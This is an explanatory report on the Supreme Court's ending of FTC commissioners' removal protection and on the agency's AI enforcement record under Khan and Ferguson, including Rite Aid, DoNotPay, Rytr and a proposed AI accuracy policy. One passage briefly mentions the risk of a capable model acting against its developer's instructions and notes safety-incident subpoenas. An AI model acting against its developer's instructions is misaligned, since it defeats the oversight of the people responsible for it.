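# Democrats' defense of FTC independence and the agency's record on artificial intelligence

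## How the FTC's independence worked and how it ended

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces U.S. laws against unfair competition and the mistreatment of consumers. Democrats want to bar presidents from firing its commissioners over policy. Some argue that without this protection the agency cannot police artificial intelligence (AI) companies fairly, because a company's standing with the White House could determine whether it faces a case. The Trump administration says a president must be free to fire the commissioners, and the Supreme Court agreed in June 2026.

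### The commission that Congress designed

Congress created the FTC in 1914 as a board. The president nominates its five commissioners and the Senate confirms them. They serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Under the FTC Act, the president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". This protection made the FTC an independent agency, one whose heads the president could not fire merely over policy differences.

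The independence was never complete. The commissioners at first elected their own chair, but today the president picks one of them. By custom the outgoing chair then resigns, which frees a seat for the new president to fill. Presidents also have a say in the agency's budget. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who defended the old arrangement in her dissent in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), acknowledged that the FTC's priorities had shifted under Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden. Removal protection meant only that a commissioner could vote against the president's wishes, or publish a dissent, without being fired for it.

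### Section 5 and how the FTC uses it

Congress has not given the FTC a general AI statute to enforce. The agency acts against AI companies mostly under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" across most of the economy.

Deception is a claim, omission or practice likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to show that the company intended to mislead anyone. If a company advertises that its app can detect skin cancer as well as a doctor but has no tests to support the claim, the advertisement is deceptive whether or not the app uses AI.

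Unfairness requires no false statement. Under a test that Congress wrote into the Act in 1994, a practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

- it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers;
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury;
- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

That leaves a good deal to judgment, particularly with a new technology. The FTC has to decide how likely a tool is to cause injury when nobody has yet been caught misusing it, and how much weight to give its honest uses.

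A case begins when the FTC's staff investigate a company. If the commissioners have reason to believe that the company broke the law, they can vote to bring a complaint before the agency's own administrative judge or in federal court. Many companies settle instead, usually through a consent order, in which the company accepts binding limits on its conduct, typically without admitting wrongdoing. A first violation of Section 5 generally carries no fine, but a company that breaks an order faces civil penalties, so the agency gets much of its leverage from its orders. The commissioners vote on whether to accept an order and can vote years later to reopen it and set it aside, so anyone who can replace the commissioners can influence old cases as well as new ones.

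### The 1935 precedent

Two Supreme Court decisions, nine years apart, differed on whether Congress could limit the president's power to fire officials. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Court upheld Woodrow Wilson's firing of the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, even though a statute required the Senate's consent and Wilson had not obtained it. Chief Justice William Howard Taft reasoned that presidents must see that the laws are carried out, and so must be able to remove the people who carry them out.

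In 1933, Franklin Roosevelt fired FTC commissioner William Humphrey two years into a seven-year term. Humphrey was a conservative who had described the FTC as a "bureaucracy gone insane", and Roosevelt wanted someone friendlier to the New Deal. Roosevelt cited none of the causes for removal listed in the statute. Humphrey died soon afterwards and his executor sued for the unpaid salary, which is why the case is called *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*.

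The Court ruled unanimously for the estate in 1935 without overruling *Myers*. The justices said the FTC exercised "no part of the executive power" because it assisted Congress by investigating and by filling in the details of a general law, and assisted the courts by hearing charges against companies. They called these functions "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". Congress later modeled dozens of agencies on the FTC.

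Later justices kept the result of *Humphrey's Executor* but abandoned much of its reasoning. In 1988 the Court acknowledged that even the powers the FTC had in 1935 would now count as executive, at least to some degree. In 2010 and 2020 it declined to extend the precedent to agencies with a different structure. By 2025 the precedent still protected FTC commissioners, but hardly anyone defended the description of the FTC it relied on.

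### The firings and the lawsuit

On the first day of his second term, in January 2025, Donald Trump made the Republican commissioner Andrew Ferguson chair. Lina Khan, who had chaired the FTC under Joe Biden, resigned a few weeks later, leaving two Republicans and two Democrats. On March 18 Trump fired both Democrats, Alvaro Bedoya and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, whom he had nominated in 2018. Bedoya and Slaughter called the firings illegal.

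Trump wrote in the letters that the commissioners' continued service was "inconsistent with" the administration's priorities, and cited Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the president's powers. He did not accuse them of inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance, so the courts had only to decide whether the removal protection was constitutional.

Both commissioners sued. Bedoya then resigned, and the district court dismissed his claims as moot, so Slaughter continued the case alone. The court ruled for her on July 17, 2025, because *Humphrey's Executor* concerned the same clause of the same statute and a trial judge cannot overrule the Supreme Court. Slaughter went back to work for a few days until an appeals court paused the ruling. She returned again in early September, when a divided panel of that court ended the pause, but Chief Justice John Roberts halted her return within a week.

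On September 22, the full Supreme Court issued a short order suspending the district court's ruling and agreed to hear the case without waiting for the appeals court to finish (*Trump v. Slaughter*, 2025). The vote was 6–3, as Dwyer reported in *Supreme Court allows Trump firing of FTC commissioner* (2025). The Court heard argument on December 8, 2025, and on June 29, 2026, again by 6–3, it upheld the firing and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

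### The majority's argument

Roberts, writing for the Supreme Court, began with Article II, which vests "the executive Power" in one president. Some delegates to the Constitutional Convention had wanted a council. Roberts wrote that the framers rejected the idea partly because members of a group can hide behind one another, while the public knows whom to blame when one person is in charge. The president needs assistants to carry out all the laws, but an assistant the president cannot dismiss can use the president's own power against the president's wishes. Roberts concluded that the power to remove them is part of executive power.

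The Constitution does not say so explicitly. Roberts relied heavily on the Decision of 1789. When the First Congress set up the first executive departments, it worded the statutes to assume that the president already had the power to remove department heads. James Madison, who led that side of the debate, said that Congress had no right to diminish that power.

The majority then readily found that the FTC exercises executive power. The agency issues rules with the force of law, investigates companies and judges some of them in-house, and sues in federal court on behalf of the United States, all under some 80 statutes. Roberts's first example of the rulemaking power was Section 5, in which Congress left the FTC to define the "startlingly abstract idea" of unfair or deceptive practices. He wrote that when an agency enforces a mandate from Congress against private parties, it exercises executive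 power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". Slaughter was therefore the president's subordinate, and the president could fire her.

Slaughter's lawyers asked the Court to uphold any removal limit that Congress could reasonably adopt, rather than trying to show that the FTC lacks executive power. Roberts replied that such a test would have no limit, since Congress could use it to shield the Environmental Protection Agency or most of the Justice Department. He also disputed that independence produces neutral experts. He argued that an agency insulated from the president is still subject to politics and tends to become more beholden to Congress, and he quoted a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now one of the dissenting justices, in support.

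This reasoning depends on the kind of power the FTC holds, not on AI, and would be the same whatever industry the agency was pursuing. But the point about Congress is relevant to the Democrats' case about AI, because it challenges their premise that a commission free of the president's control is fair.

### The dissent, and a warning from inside the majority

Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, rejected the starting point. The only removal power the Constitution spells out is impeachment, which belongs to Congress. Parliament often restricted the English Crown's power to fire high officials, and Sotomayor thought it unlikely that the framers had silently given the president more power than the king had. Alexander Hamilton wrote in *The Federalist* No. 77, one of the essays urging ratification, that the Senate's consent would be needed "to displace as well as to appoint"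 officers. (Roberts answered that "displace" may have meant "replace".) Since 1887, when Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate railroads, more than a dozen presidents had accepted commissions with removal protections without vetoing one.

She also denied that the FTC had grown too powerful for the 1935 decision to cover it. The agency could already investigate, make rules and bring enforcement actions at the time. If Congress had since given it a power it should not have, the Court could have struck down that power and left the protection in place.

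Sotomayor's warning about favoritism is the part of her dissent closest to the argument about AI. She wrote that removal protection kept presidents from using agencies to punish enemies and reward allies, and that businesses had planned on the assumption that political favor would not decide everything. She added that the limit on party membership means little once a president can fire everyone from the other party. On the day of the ruling, the FTC had two of its five commissioners left. Her argument was about incentives, and she did not try to prove that the FTC had already gone easy on a friend of the president. She said that neither side knew for certain how the change would turn out, and she saw that uncertainty as a reason to leave the choice to Congress and the president.

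Neil Gorsuch voted with the majority but worried about the result. He wrote that Congress had given independent agencies broad powers to make rules and decide disputes, quite possibly because it believed that presidents would not control them. Presidents now control those powers, including the agencies' power to judge cases in-house. A business out of favor might survive an investigation by one agency, but he questioned whether it could survive several acting together. Congress granted these powers by simple majority but may need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to take them back, because a president would probably veto the attempt.

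Gorsuch and the dissenters agree on much of the danger, but many defenders of the FTC would dislike his remedy. He wants the courts to stop Congress from delegating so much power, and he cites the FTC's authority to define unfair or deceptive practices as one example of excessive delegation. If a majority of the Court followed him, the agency's main tool against AI companies would be weaker no matter who sat on the commission.

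### Why the Federal Reserve came out differently

The same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five Supreme Court justices refused to let Trump remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, while her lawsuit continues. Trump had tried to fire her in August 2025 over an allegation that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. Roberts wrote this opinion too, joined by Brett Kavanaugh and the three *Slaughter* dissenters. They held that the Federal Reserve Act entitled Cook to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, and that a social media post calling on her to resign did not meet that requirement. They left the lower courts to decide whether the allegation is true and whether it would be sufficient cause to remove her.

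The majority also upheld the Federal Reserve's removal protection on historical grounds, although the administration had not challenged it. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second in 1816, and directors answerable to private shareholders largely ran both, because the founders feared that politicians would manipulate the currency. In the majority's view, the Federal Reserve continues that tradition and the FTC has no comparable predecessor. Roberts added in a footnote that the ruling did not mean Congress could give the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy", so Congress cannot count on keeping consumer protection independent by moving it there.

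Critics have challenged the distinction on several grounds. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented in *Cook*, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). An essay in The Regulatory Review, *The Fate of Independent Adjudication and the Civil Service* (2026), calls Roberts's claims about the early banks historically inaccurate. Sotomayor's objection is harder to dismiss. The Court said it spared the Federal Reserve for fear that political interference would corrupt its decisions, and Congress had much the same fear when it set up the FTC. The difference between the two is the age of the precedent, which does little to show which agency needs independence more.

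### What the ruling settled

A president may now fire an FTC commissioner for any reason or none. The justices struck down only the removal protection, so the five seats, the seven-year terms, the party limit and Section 5 all remain law. The party limit stops a president from appointing a fourth member of one party but does not require anyone to fill the other seats.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concluded that the president can now likely fire members of dozens of similar commissions at will, though Congress could still try other restraints, such as quorum rules. Roberts expressly left open whether the ruling applies to judges on bodies outside the regular judiciary, such as the Tax Court.

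The larger uncertainty is whether Congress may still protect "inferior officers", who work under an agency's heads, or administrative law judges, or ordinary civil servants. The majority did not address this. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that some of the majority's language was "exceptionally broad". Roberts quoted Madison on a chain of dependence that runs from the president down to "the lowest officers". Read literally, that chain would include the staff lawyers who investigate AI companies and the in-house judge who hears the FTC's cases, but no court has yet decided whether it does.

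## The AI cases brought under Lina Khan and what became of them

Lina Khan chaired the FTC from June 2021 to January 2025, when commissioners still had removal protection. She thought consumer law already covered AI, so she did not wait for Congress to pass an AI law. When the FTC announced a group of AI cases in September 2024, she said they made clear that "there is no AI exemption from the laws on the books".

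The agency asked AI companies for the same evidence it asked of everyone else. In *Operation AI Comply*, a post for businesses on the FTC's blog, Ensor (2024) explained that a company needs a reasonable basis for any claim about its product, whether or not the claim mentions AI. "A lie in robot's clothing is still a lie," she wrote. She also warned that the agency's technologists could examine a product to check whether it used AI at all.

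The policy went beyond advertising. In a summary of its AI work under Khan, the FTC (2025) listed orders that barred companies from training AI models on improperly obtained data and a rule against fake reviews, including AI-generated ones. It also listed a case alleging that NGL Labs, which ran an anonymous messaging app, falsely claimed its AI filtered out cyberbullying. The order in that case bans the company from offering such apps to anyone under 18.

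### Rite Aid's facial recognition

The FTC's most far-reaching AI case under Khan concerned a company's use of AI on its own customers. On December 19, 2023, the agency sued the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition, seven months after issuing a policy statement that warned businesses about biometric data, according to Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023). The main charge was unfairness.

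According to the FTC, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other trouble. It built a database of tens of thousands of images, many of them of poor quality, taken from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories. The system produced thousands of false matches, including some between customers and people added to the database after incidents thousands of miles away. Employees who trusted the alerts followed customers, searched them, ordered them out or called the police.

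The FTC objected to Rite Aid's lack of safeguards and did not argue that facial recognition is unlawful in itself. Rite Aid allegedly never asked its vendors whether they had tested the system's accuracy, did not test it before or after installing it, and did not adequately train the employees who acted on its alerts. False alerts were more likely in stores in areas where Black or Asian residents were the largest group. Customers could hardly have avoided the harm, since Rite Aid did not tell them about the system and discouraged employees from mentioning it.

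Rite Aid settled, so no court decided whether the FTC's allegations were true. The order bars the company from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and requires it to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. Rite Aid also settled a charge that it had violated a 2010 order on data security. In a statement carried by Chain Store Age, the company said it had used the technology in a "small group of stores" and had stopped more than three years earlier, before the investigation began.

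The vote was 3–0, but all three commissioners were Democrats and the other two seats were empty, so the vote is not evidence that Republicans supported using unfairness this way.

### Operation AI Comply

By September 2024, two Republicans, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, had joined the commission. On September 25, the FTC announced Operation AI Comply, a group of five enforcement actions. All five commissioners voted for four of them. The fifth, against the AI writing service Rytr, passed 3–2 with both Republicans opposed. Khan did not need Republican votes to bring any of the cases, so the four unanimous votes are good evidence that both parties thought those cases were sound.

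DoNotPay advertised its online subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". It told customers they could "sue for assault without a lawyer" and said it would replace the $200 billion legal industry with AI. It also offered to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the customer's email address. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and had not retained any lawyers.

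This was a deception case, so the agency did not have to show that anyone had lost a lawsuit by relying on the chatbot. The proposed consent order required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, warn people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the service's limits, and stop claiming without evidence that it could substitute for a professional. DoNotPay neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. Khan joined Holyoak's separate statement supporting the case.

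The other three companies sold online stores, or training in how to run them, as a way to make easy money with AI:

- **Ascend Ecom** said its "cutting edge" AI tools would help customers earn thousands of dollars a month in passive income. It charged tens of thousands of dollars to open stores on sites such as Amazon and Walmart, and required customers to spend tens of thousands more on inventory. The FTC alleged that almost none of them made the promised income and that they lost at least $25 million in total.
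- **Ecommerce Empire Builders** sold training for almost $2,000 and ready-made stores for as much as $35,000. It advertised earnings of $10,000 a month, for which the FTC said it had no evidence. The agency alleged that its chief executive, Peter Prusinowski, had used customers' money to enrich himself.
- **FBA Machine** promised a "risk-free" business with AI-powered software to help set prices. According to the FTC, its owner had run the same scheme as Passive Scaling and changed the name after customers demanded refunds and sued. The agency put the cost to consumers at more than $15.9 million. It had filed this case in June 2024 and included it in the September announcement.

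The FTC charged all three with deception. As Ensor explained, it also relied on the Business Opportunity Rule, which requires sellers of money-making opportunities to disclose certain information to buyers, and on the Consumer Review Fairness Act, which protects customers' right to post honest reviews. Ascend, for example, allegedly threatened to withhold promised refunds from customers who criticized it online. Federal courts temporarily halted all three businesses and put them under receivers while the lawsuits continued.

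The companies in these three cases used AI mostly as a sales pitch. The FTC could have sued over the same earnings claims if they had promised a secret formula instead. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) wrote that the four unanimous cases "fit squarely within the FTC's enforcement tradition". That helps explain the Republican votes, but it also makes them weak evidence of how the two parties would handle a harder question about AI.

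### The report on AI partnerships

Khan's FTC also looked at the leading AI developers, but its focus there was competition. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency demand confidential information from companies without accusing them of anything. In January 2024 the agency used this power to study three partnerships between cloud computing companies and AI developers: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion, according to the FTC.

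FTC staff released their report on January 17, 2025, three days before Trump took office. According to the FTC's summary, the cloud companies received equity and a share of revenue, while the developers agreed to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. Some of the money therefore returned to the investors as sales. The investors also gained varying rights to be consulted, to exercise control or to limit the developers' dealings with others, and saw confidential information about models, chips and finances.

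Staff warned that the deals could affect other developers' access to computing power and engineers, make it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to change providers, and give the cloud companies information that their rivals lacked. The report did not find that any company had broken the law.

All five commissioners voted to publish it, but Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected to the chapter on future risks. He argued that the study was quick and covered only three partnerships, and that the staff had said analyzing the effects on competition was beyond its scope. He told readers to skip the chapter or treat it "with tremendous skepticism". He also warned the FTC not to "charge headlong to regulate AI", but insisted that it keep large technology companies from using control of AI developers to blunt competition.

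Holyoak (2025) shared his objection in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* and proposed examining a different question, whether contracts between these companies might lead to products that restrict free speech.

Ferguson had warned in September 2024, before the election, that a "knee-jerk regulatory response" to AI would squelch innovation. Trump had chosen him as the next chair by the time of the later statement, so that statement could look like a preview of White House policy. But Ferguson held these views while he still had removal protection, which makes it harder to attribute his later caution about AI simply to presidential control.

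### What Ferguson's FTC continued

The four unanimous cases survived the change of administration. The commissioners approved DoNotPay's final order on January 16, 2025, while Khan was still chair, and the FTC announced it in February, after Ferguson had taken over. The commission then settled the other three cases by votes of 3–0, with only Republicans voting.

| Company | Date | Amount in the order | Vote |
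|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | Approved January 16, 2025 | $193,000 | 5–0 |
| Ecommerce Empire Builders | Entered by the court May 8, 2025 | $9,786,124, partly suspended | 3–0 |
| Ascend Ecom | Filed June 23, 2025 | $25 million, partly suspended | 3–0 |
| FBA Machine | Announced July 30, 2025 | $15.7 million, partly suspended | 3–0 |

The three settlements permanently ban the sellers from marketing business opportunities. The FTC said Prusinowski had to surrender rental properties and luxury watches. It required Ascend's operators to hand over bank accounts and the proceeds of property sales, and it also pursued money that the wife of FBA Machine's owner had received from the scheme. Customers will probably recover much less than the amounts in the table, because the defendants could not pay in full. The defendants owe the suspended part of those amounts only if they lied about their finances.

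Ferguson's FTC brought similar cases. In March 2025 it sued Click Profit, another seller of online stores, which had promised "guaranteed passive income using cutting-edge AI technology", according to a statement quoted by PPC Land. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) counted three more cases over deceptive AI marketing since April 2025, against Air AI, Growth Cave and Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text.

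The FTC (2025) alleged that Air AI told business owners its "conversational AI" could replace human customer service staff and help them make large sums. In March 2026 the company and its owners accepted an $18 million judgment and a ban on selling business opportunities. The FTC said they will pay only $50,000 of the judgment because they cannot afford the rest. Growth Cave's operators accepted a similar ban in January 2026 over a scheme that allegedly cost consumers nearly $50 million. In the FTC's announcement, Christopher Mufarrige, head of its consumer protection bureau, credited "the Trump-Vance FTC" with making fraud a priority again. That name ties the agency to the administration, but the alleged fraud resembled schemes that Khan's FTC had pursued.

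Cox Media Group, a media and marketing company, and two smaller firms told advertisers that an AI product could target ads using conversations picked up by people's smart devices, and that those people had agreed to it. The FTC alleged that both claims were false. The three firms agreed to pay $930,000 in total. The commission, whose only members were Ferguson and Mark Meador, voted 2–0 to make the orders final in August 2026, PPC Land reported.

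These cases are strong evidence that the FTC kept policing AI after Trump took control of it, but they are a weak test of favoritism. None of the defendants was a leading AI developer, and a president has little reason to protect sellers of worthless online stores.

The FTC turned to larger companies in September 2025, when it opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or confidant. Using its Section 6(b) power again, it ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor the chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, its parent company Meta, OpenAI, Snap and Elon Musk's xAI. The inquiry dealt with harm from the chatbots themselves, not just exaggerated advertising. But the orders only required answers and did not accuse the companies of breaking the law or make them change their products.

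### Little about the most capable models

Under both chairs, the FTC's AI cases have mostly concerned false marketing and fraud. Even when a case involved safety, the FTC often objected to what the company had claimed. It accused Evolv of making false claims about an AI security screening system, and IntelliVision of claiming without adequate evidence that its facial recognition was free of racial and gender bias. Khan's FTC came closest to challenging the behavior of a generative AI product in January 2025, when it referred a complaint against Snap to the Justice Department over alleged risks to young users of its My AI chatbot.

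Under Khan, the agency filed no complaint over the safety of the most capable models, such as the risk that one might help someone carry out a cyberattack or act against its developer's instructions. The law is part of the reason. Deception is hard to show if a developer has made only vague promises about how its model will behave. An unfairness case like the one against Rite Aid would avoid that problem, but it might have to rest on an injury that had not yet happened. Rite Aid's customers had already been searched and accused. The agency moved closer to such questions in 2026, when it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over recent safety incidents, as Curi reported in *Scoop* (2026).

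## What changed under Andrew Ferguson: Rytr, state AI laws and the AI developers

Rytr was the only Operation AI Comply case that divided the commissioners by party, and the only one the FTC undid after Ferguson took charge. The commissioners disagreed about how responsible the maker of an AI tool is for what its customers might do with it. Ferguson's later actions were less clearly lenient. In 2026 the FTC proposed a policy that would expose AI developers to deception charges over how they shape their models' answers, and it opened an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic.

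### The review generator

Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with 43 "use cases", such as emails, blog posts and product descriptions. From April 2021, these included "Testimonial & Review". According to the FTC's *Complaint*, a user picked a language and a tone, such as "urgent" or "critical", entered a few keywords and received up to three reviews to copy. A subscription with unlimited output cost $29 a month.

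The reviews contained details that the user had not supplied. When one user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", the tool returned a first-person review, written as if by a dog owner, saying that the pet smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. Another user asked for a review of a roof inspection and got one written as if by a roofer who had used the company for more than two years. The FTC alleged that such reviews would almost certainly be false for anyone who posted them.

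Rytr's usage records were the strongest part of the case. Twenty-four subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One had generated over 83,000 for packing and moving services. Another generated more than 39,200 in a single month, or over 1,200 a day, for "replica" designer handbags and watches. A third signed up with a business email address and generated thousands of reviews for a business of the same name.

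The commission charged Rytr under Section 5 with unfairness and with giving its customers the "means and instrumentalities" of deception. Under the second theory, a company that supplies others with the means to deceive the public breaks the law itself, even if it never deals with a consumer. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, traced this theory to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a clothing company that falsely labeled its goods as wool. The company argued that it had deceived nobody, because the retailers who bought the goods knew the labels were false. The Court held it responsible anyway, because it had given retailers the means to defraud shoppers.

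Rytr settled without admitting or denying the allegations. On December 16, 2024, the commission finalized the consent order, again by 3–2. The FTC's *Decision and Order* barred Rytr for 20 years from selling or advertising any service dedicated to generating reviews or promoted for that purpose. It required no payment and did not restrict the company's other writing tools. Rytr had already withdrawn the review feature by the time the FTC announced the case, so the order mattered mainly as a signal to other AI companies.

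Those companies' backers, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and two technology trade groups, objected that the agency was punishing Rytr for a service that other people might misuse. In its replies, the FTC (2024) called the case "narrowly focused" and denied that merely offering a review generator would break the law. Consumer groups supported the case. Truth in Advertising (2024) argued that fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, had made markets less efficient. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two other groups wanted the FTC to go further and make Rytr restrict its output when a prompt was clearly written to produce reviews in bulk.

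### The two dissents

Ferguson accepted that a company can be liable for supplying the means of deception, but said courts had traditionally limited the theory to two kinds of cases. In one, the product is itself deceptive or has no honest use, like the punch boards that manufacturers once made for illegal store lotteries. In the other, the supplier makes misleading claims that others repeat to consumers. Rytr had made no false statement, and a customer could use its tool to draft an honest review.

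Ferguson argued that when a product has both honest and dishonest uses, the FTC must show that the supplier knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would use it to break the law. Otherwise, he said, the makers of pencils, printers and smartphones would be liable too. He cited the Supreme Court's 1984 decision on Sony's Betamax video recorder, which people could use to copy television programs illegally. The Court refused to hold Sony liable because the recorder also had substantial lawful uses.

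Both dissenters stressed that the FTC had not identified a single Rytr-generated review that anyone had posted. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2024) wrote, "Unfairness requires proof—not speculation—of harm." She also objected to using a settlement to advance a theory that a court would probably reject. Other companies watch settlements and may change their products in response, even though no judge has tested the claim.

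Ferguson also called the commission's "aggressive move into AI regulation" premature, because he thought neither critics nor enthusiasts understood what the technology could do. He argued that punishing a product that helps people write threatened free speech. By the commission's reasoning, he said, the FTC could ban Microsoft Word because someone might use it to write a fake review.

Ferguson still supported action against people who use AI to deceive. He wrote in his Rytr dissent that the law should punish people who lie with generative AI just as it would if they had used "quill and parchment". In remarks two days later, Ferguson (2024) gave faked endorsements and AI-generated videos that misrepresent a product as examples of deception for the FTC to pursue.

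### How each side applied the unfairness test

The commissioners disagreed most about whether Rytr's tool was likely to cause substantial injury. The Democratic majority argued that nobody has hired enough movers to write 83,000 honest reviews, so the reviews were probably generated to be posted as fakes, which would mislead shoppers and take sales from honest businesses. Holyoak answered that a draft harms no one until somebody posts it, and that the majority had simply assumed customers would post drafts without correcting them.

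Because a likely injury is enough, the majority did not strictly need to point to a posted review. Holyoak acknowledged in a footnote that some of the bulk drafts would probably have been fake if anyone had used them. But online reviews are public and the FTC had seen Rytr's records, so the lack of even one match between them weakens its case.

The majority had a stronger argument that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and neither dissenter contested it. The reviews looked real, and shoppers had no practical way to tell that they were not.

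The majority overstated its case when it alleged that the tool had little or no legitimate use, since a customer could easily want help writing one honest review. Holyoak argued that the tool saved time and might produce reviews that people would not otherwise have written. She thought even an invented detail could be useful, because a draft that mentioned shedding might remind a dog owner that the shampoo had made the shedding worse.

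Most of these benefits do not depend on generating thousands of reviews. Holyoak saw value in unlimited plans, which spare customers from word limits, but that hardly justifies generating 39,200 reviews of replica goods in a month. Restrictions on bulk generation, which EPIC and its allies had wanted in addition to the ban, would have kept most of the benefit and prevented most of the likely harm. The majority had a reasonable argument against the way Rytr ran the service, but a weaker one for banning it altogether.

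### The reversal

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the FTC to review its past orders and "seek to modify or set-aside any that unduly burden AI innovation". The plan also called for a review of FTC investigations, according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*. On December 22, 2025, the commission voted 2–0 to set aside the Rytr order, which was its first action under the plan, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans, were by then the only commissioners, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025).

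The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* closely followed the reasoning of the two dissents. It said that Rytr had not written deceptive marketing material, that its tool had honest uses, and that the commission had never alleged that the company knew or should have known that customers were using the reviews to deceive. It also rejected the unfairness charge, saying the complaint gave too little support for a likely injury and dismissed the tool's benefits without evidence.

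The point about knowledge exposed a real flaw in the complaint, though perhaps one the FTC could have repaired. The agency had described Rytr's records but had not argued that they gave the company reason to suspect fraud. That argument is not hard to make if a customer signs up in a business's name and generates thousands of reviews of that business.

The policy ground depended on the legal one. Ferguson and Meador reasoned that an order that corrects no violation doesn't help consumers and therefore unduly burdens innovation. They gave no example of a product the ban had held back. The FTC Act lets the commission reopen an order if the facts or the law have changed, or if the public interest requires it, and they relied only on the public interest. Rytr agreed to the reversal, and no court ruled on the original case or on the decision to abandon it.

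The AI Action Plan gave Ferguson an occasion to act, but he had already held his legal view for fifteen months before the reversal. The reversal is therefore poor evidence that he changed his mind to suit the president.

The FTC continued to pursue fake reviews. The same month, it sent companies letters about complying with its 2024 rule against them. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) described this as a move away from the technology and toward the people who publish the reviews. The new approach lets honest users keep using a tool like Rytr's, but it gives the FTC more work because the agency has to find the many businesses that post fakes instead of stopping one supplier.

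### The proposed policy on AI accuracy

The FTC took a much broader view of AI companies' liability the following summer. In December 2025 Trump had signed Executive Order 14365, which gave the agency 90 days to issue a policy statement on state AI laws. According to *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026), the policy statement had to explain when the FTC Act's ban on deception preempts state laws that require changes to "the truthful outputs of AI models". Preemption means that federal law overrides state law where the two conflict.

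The FTC published its proposal on July 1, 2026, more than three months late and two days after the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire commissioners. Ferguson and Meador approved it 2–0.

Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the theory. AI companies have told customers, explicitly or by implication, that their systems are designed to give accurate answers and do what users ask, so users expect this. A company that secretly trains its model to serve some other aim, such as an ideological one, misleads them and may violate Section 5. Mistakes caused by the technology's limits are not deceptive under this theory, but a company could still be liable for misrepresenting how often its model makes them.

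The FTC's main example of a state law that might cause this deception came from Colorado, whose original AI Act required companies to guard against outputs that disadvantaged some groups, even unintentionally. Colorado had already repealed that version, Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, but the FTC said the replacement raised similar concerns. A developer worried about liability for discrimination might alter its model's answers without telling users. The agency said that obeying state law would be no defense, and that federal law might preempt a state law that required such conduct.

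An obvious problem with the preemption claim is that the FTC accepts that a company can avoid deceiving users by telling them, prominently and repeatedly, what its model is designed to do. A developer could therefore usually obey both Colorado and the FTC by adjusting the model and disclosing the adjustment. That would be impossible only if a state law prevented disclosure. Arnold & Porter suggests that the FTC could argue more loosely that state laws obstruct the purpose of Section 5 by pushing companies toward changes that are hard to explain fully. But a policy statement only announces how an agency reads the law, and a court would have to accept that reading before any state law was preempted.

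In a joint comment with two other advocacy groups, the digital rights organization EFF (2026) argued that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC an "arbiter" of which AI answers are accurate enough. The groups also said that the agency has no authority to preempt state AI laws that Congress has left in place, and that vague standards would let officials pressure developers informally. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputed the proposal's premise that correcting a system's bias makes it less accurate.

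Arnold & Porter expects businesses to complain that the FTC has not clearly defined "accuracy" or "ideological objectives", and that a general-purpose model must balance accuracy against safety and other aims. Some businesses might still welcome a federal argument against a patchwork of state laws. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, supported the proposal's starting point, treating the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue because people increasingly get their information from them.

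In Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), Keith Fentonmiller complained that the FTC had not identified one false advertisement or deceived consumer. Ferguson had made much the same complaint in his Rytr dissent, where he also warned that "we should not bend the law to get at AI" and defended AI writing tools on free speech grounds.

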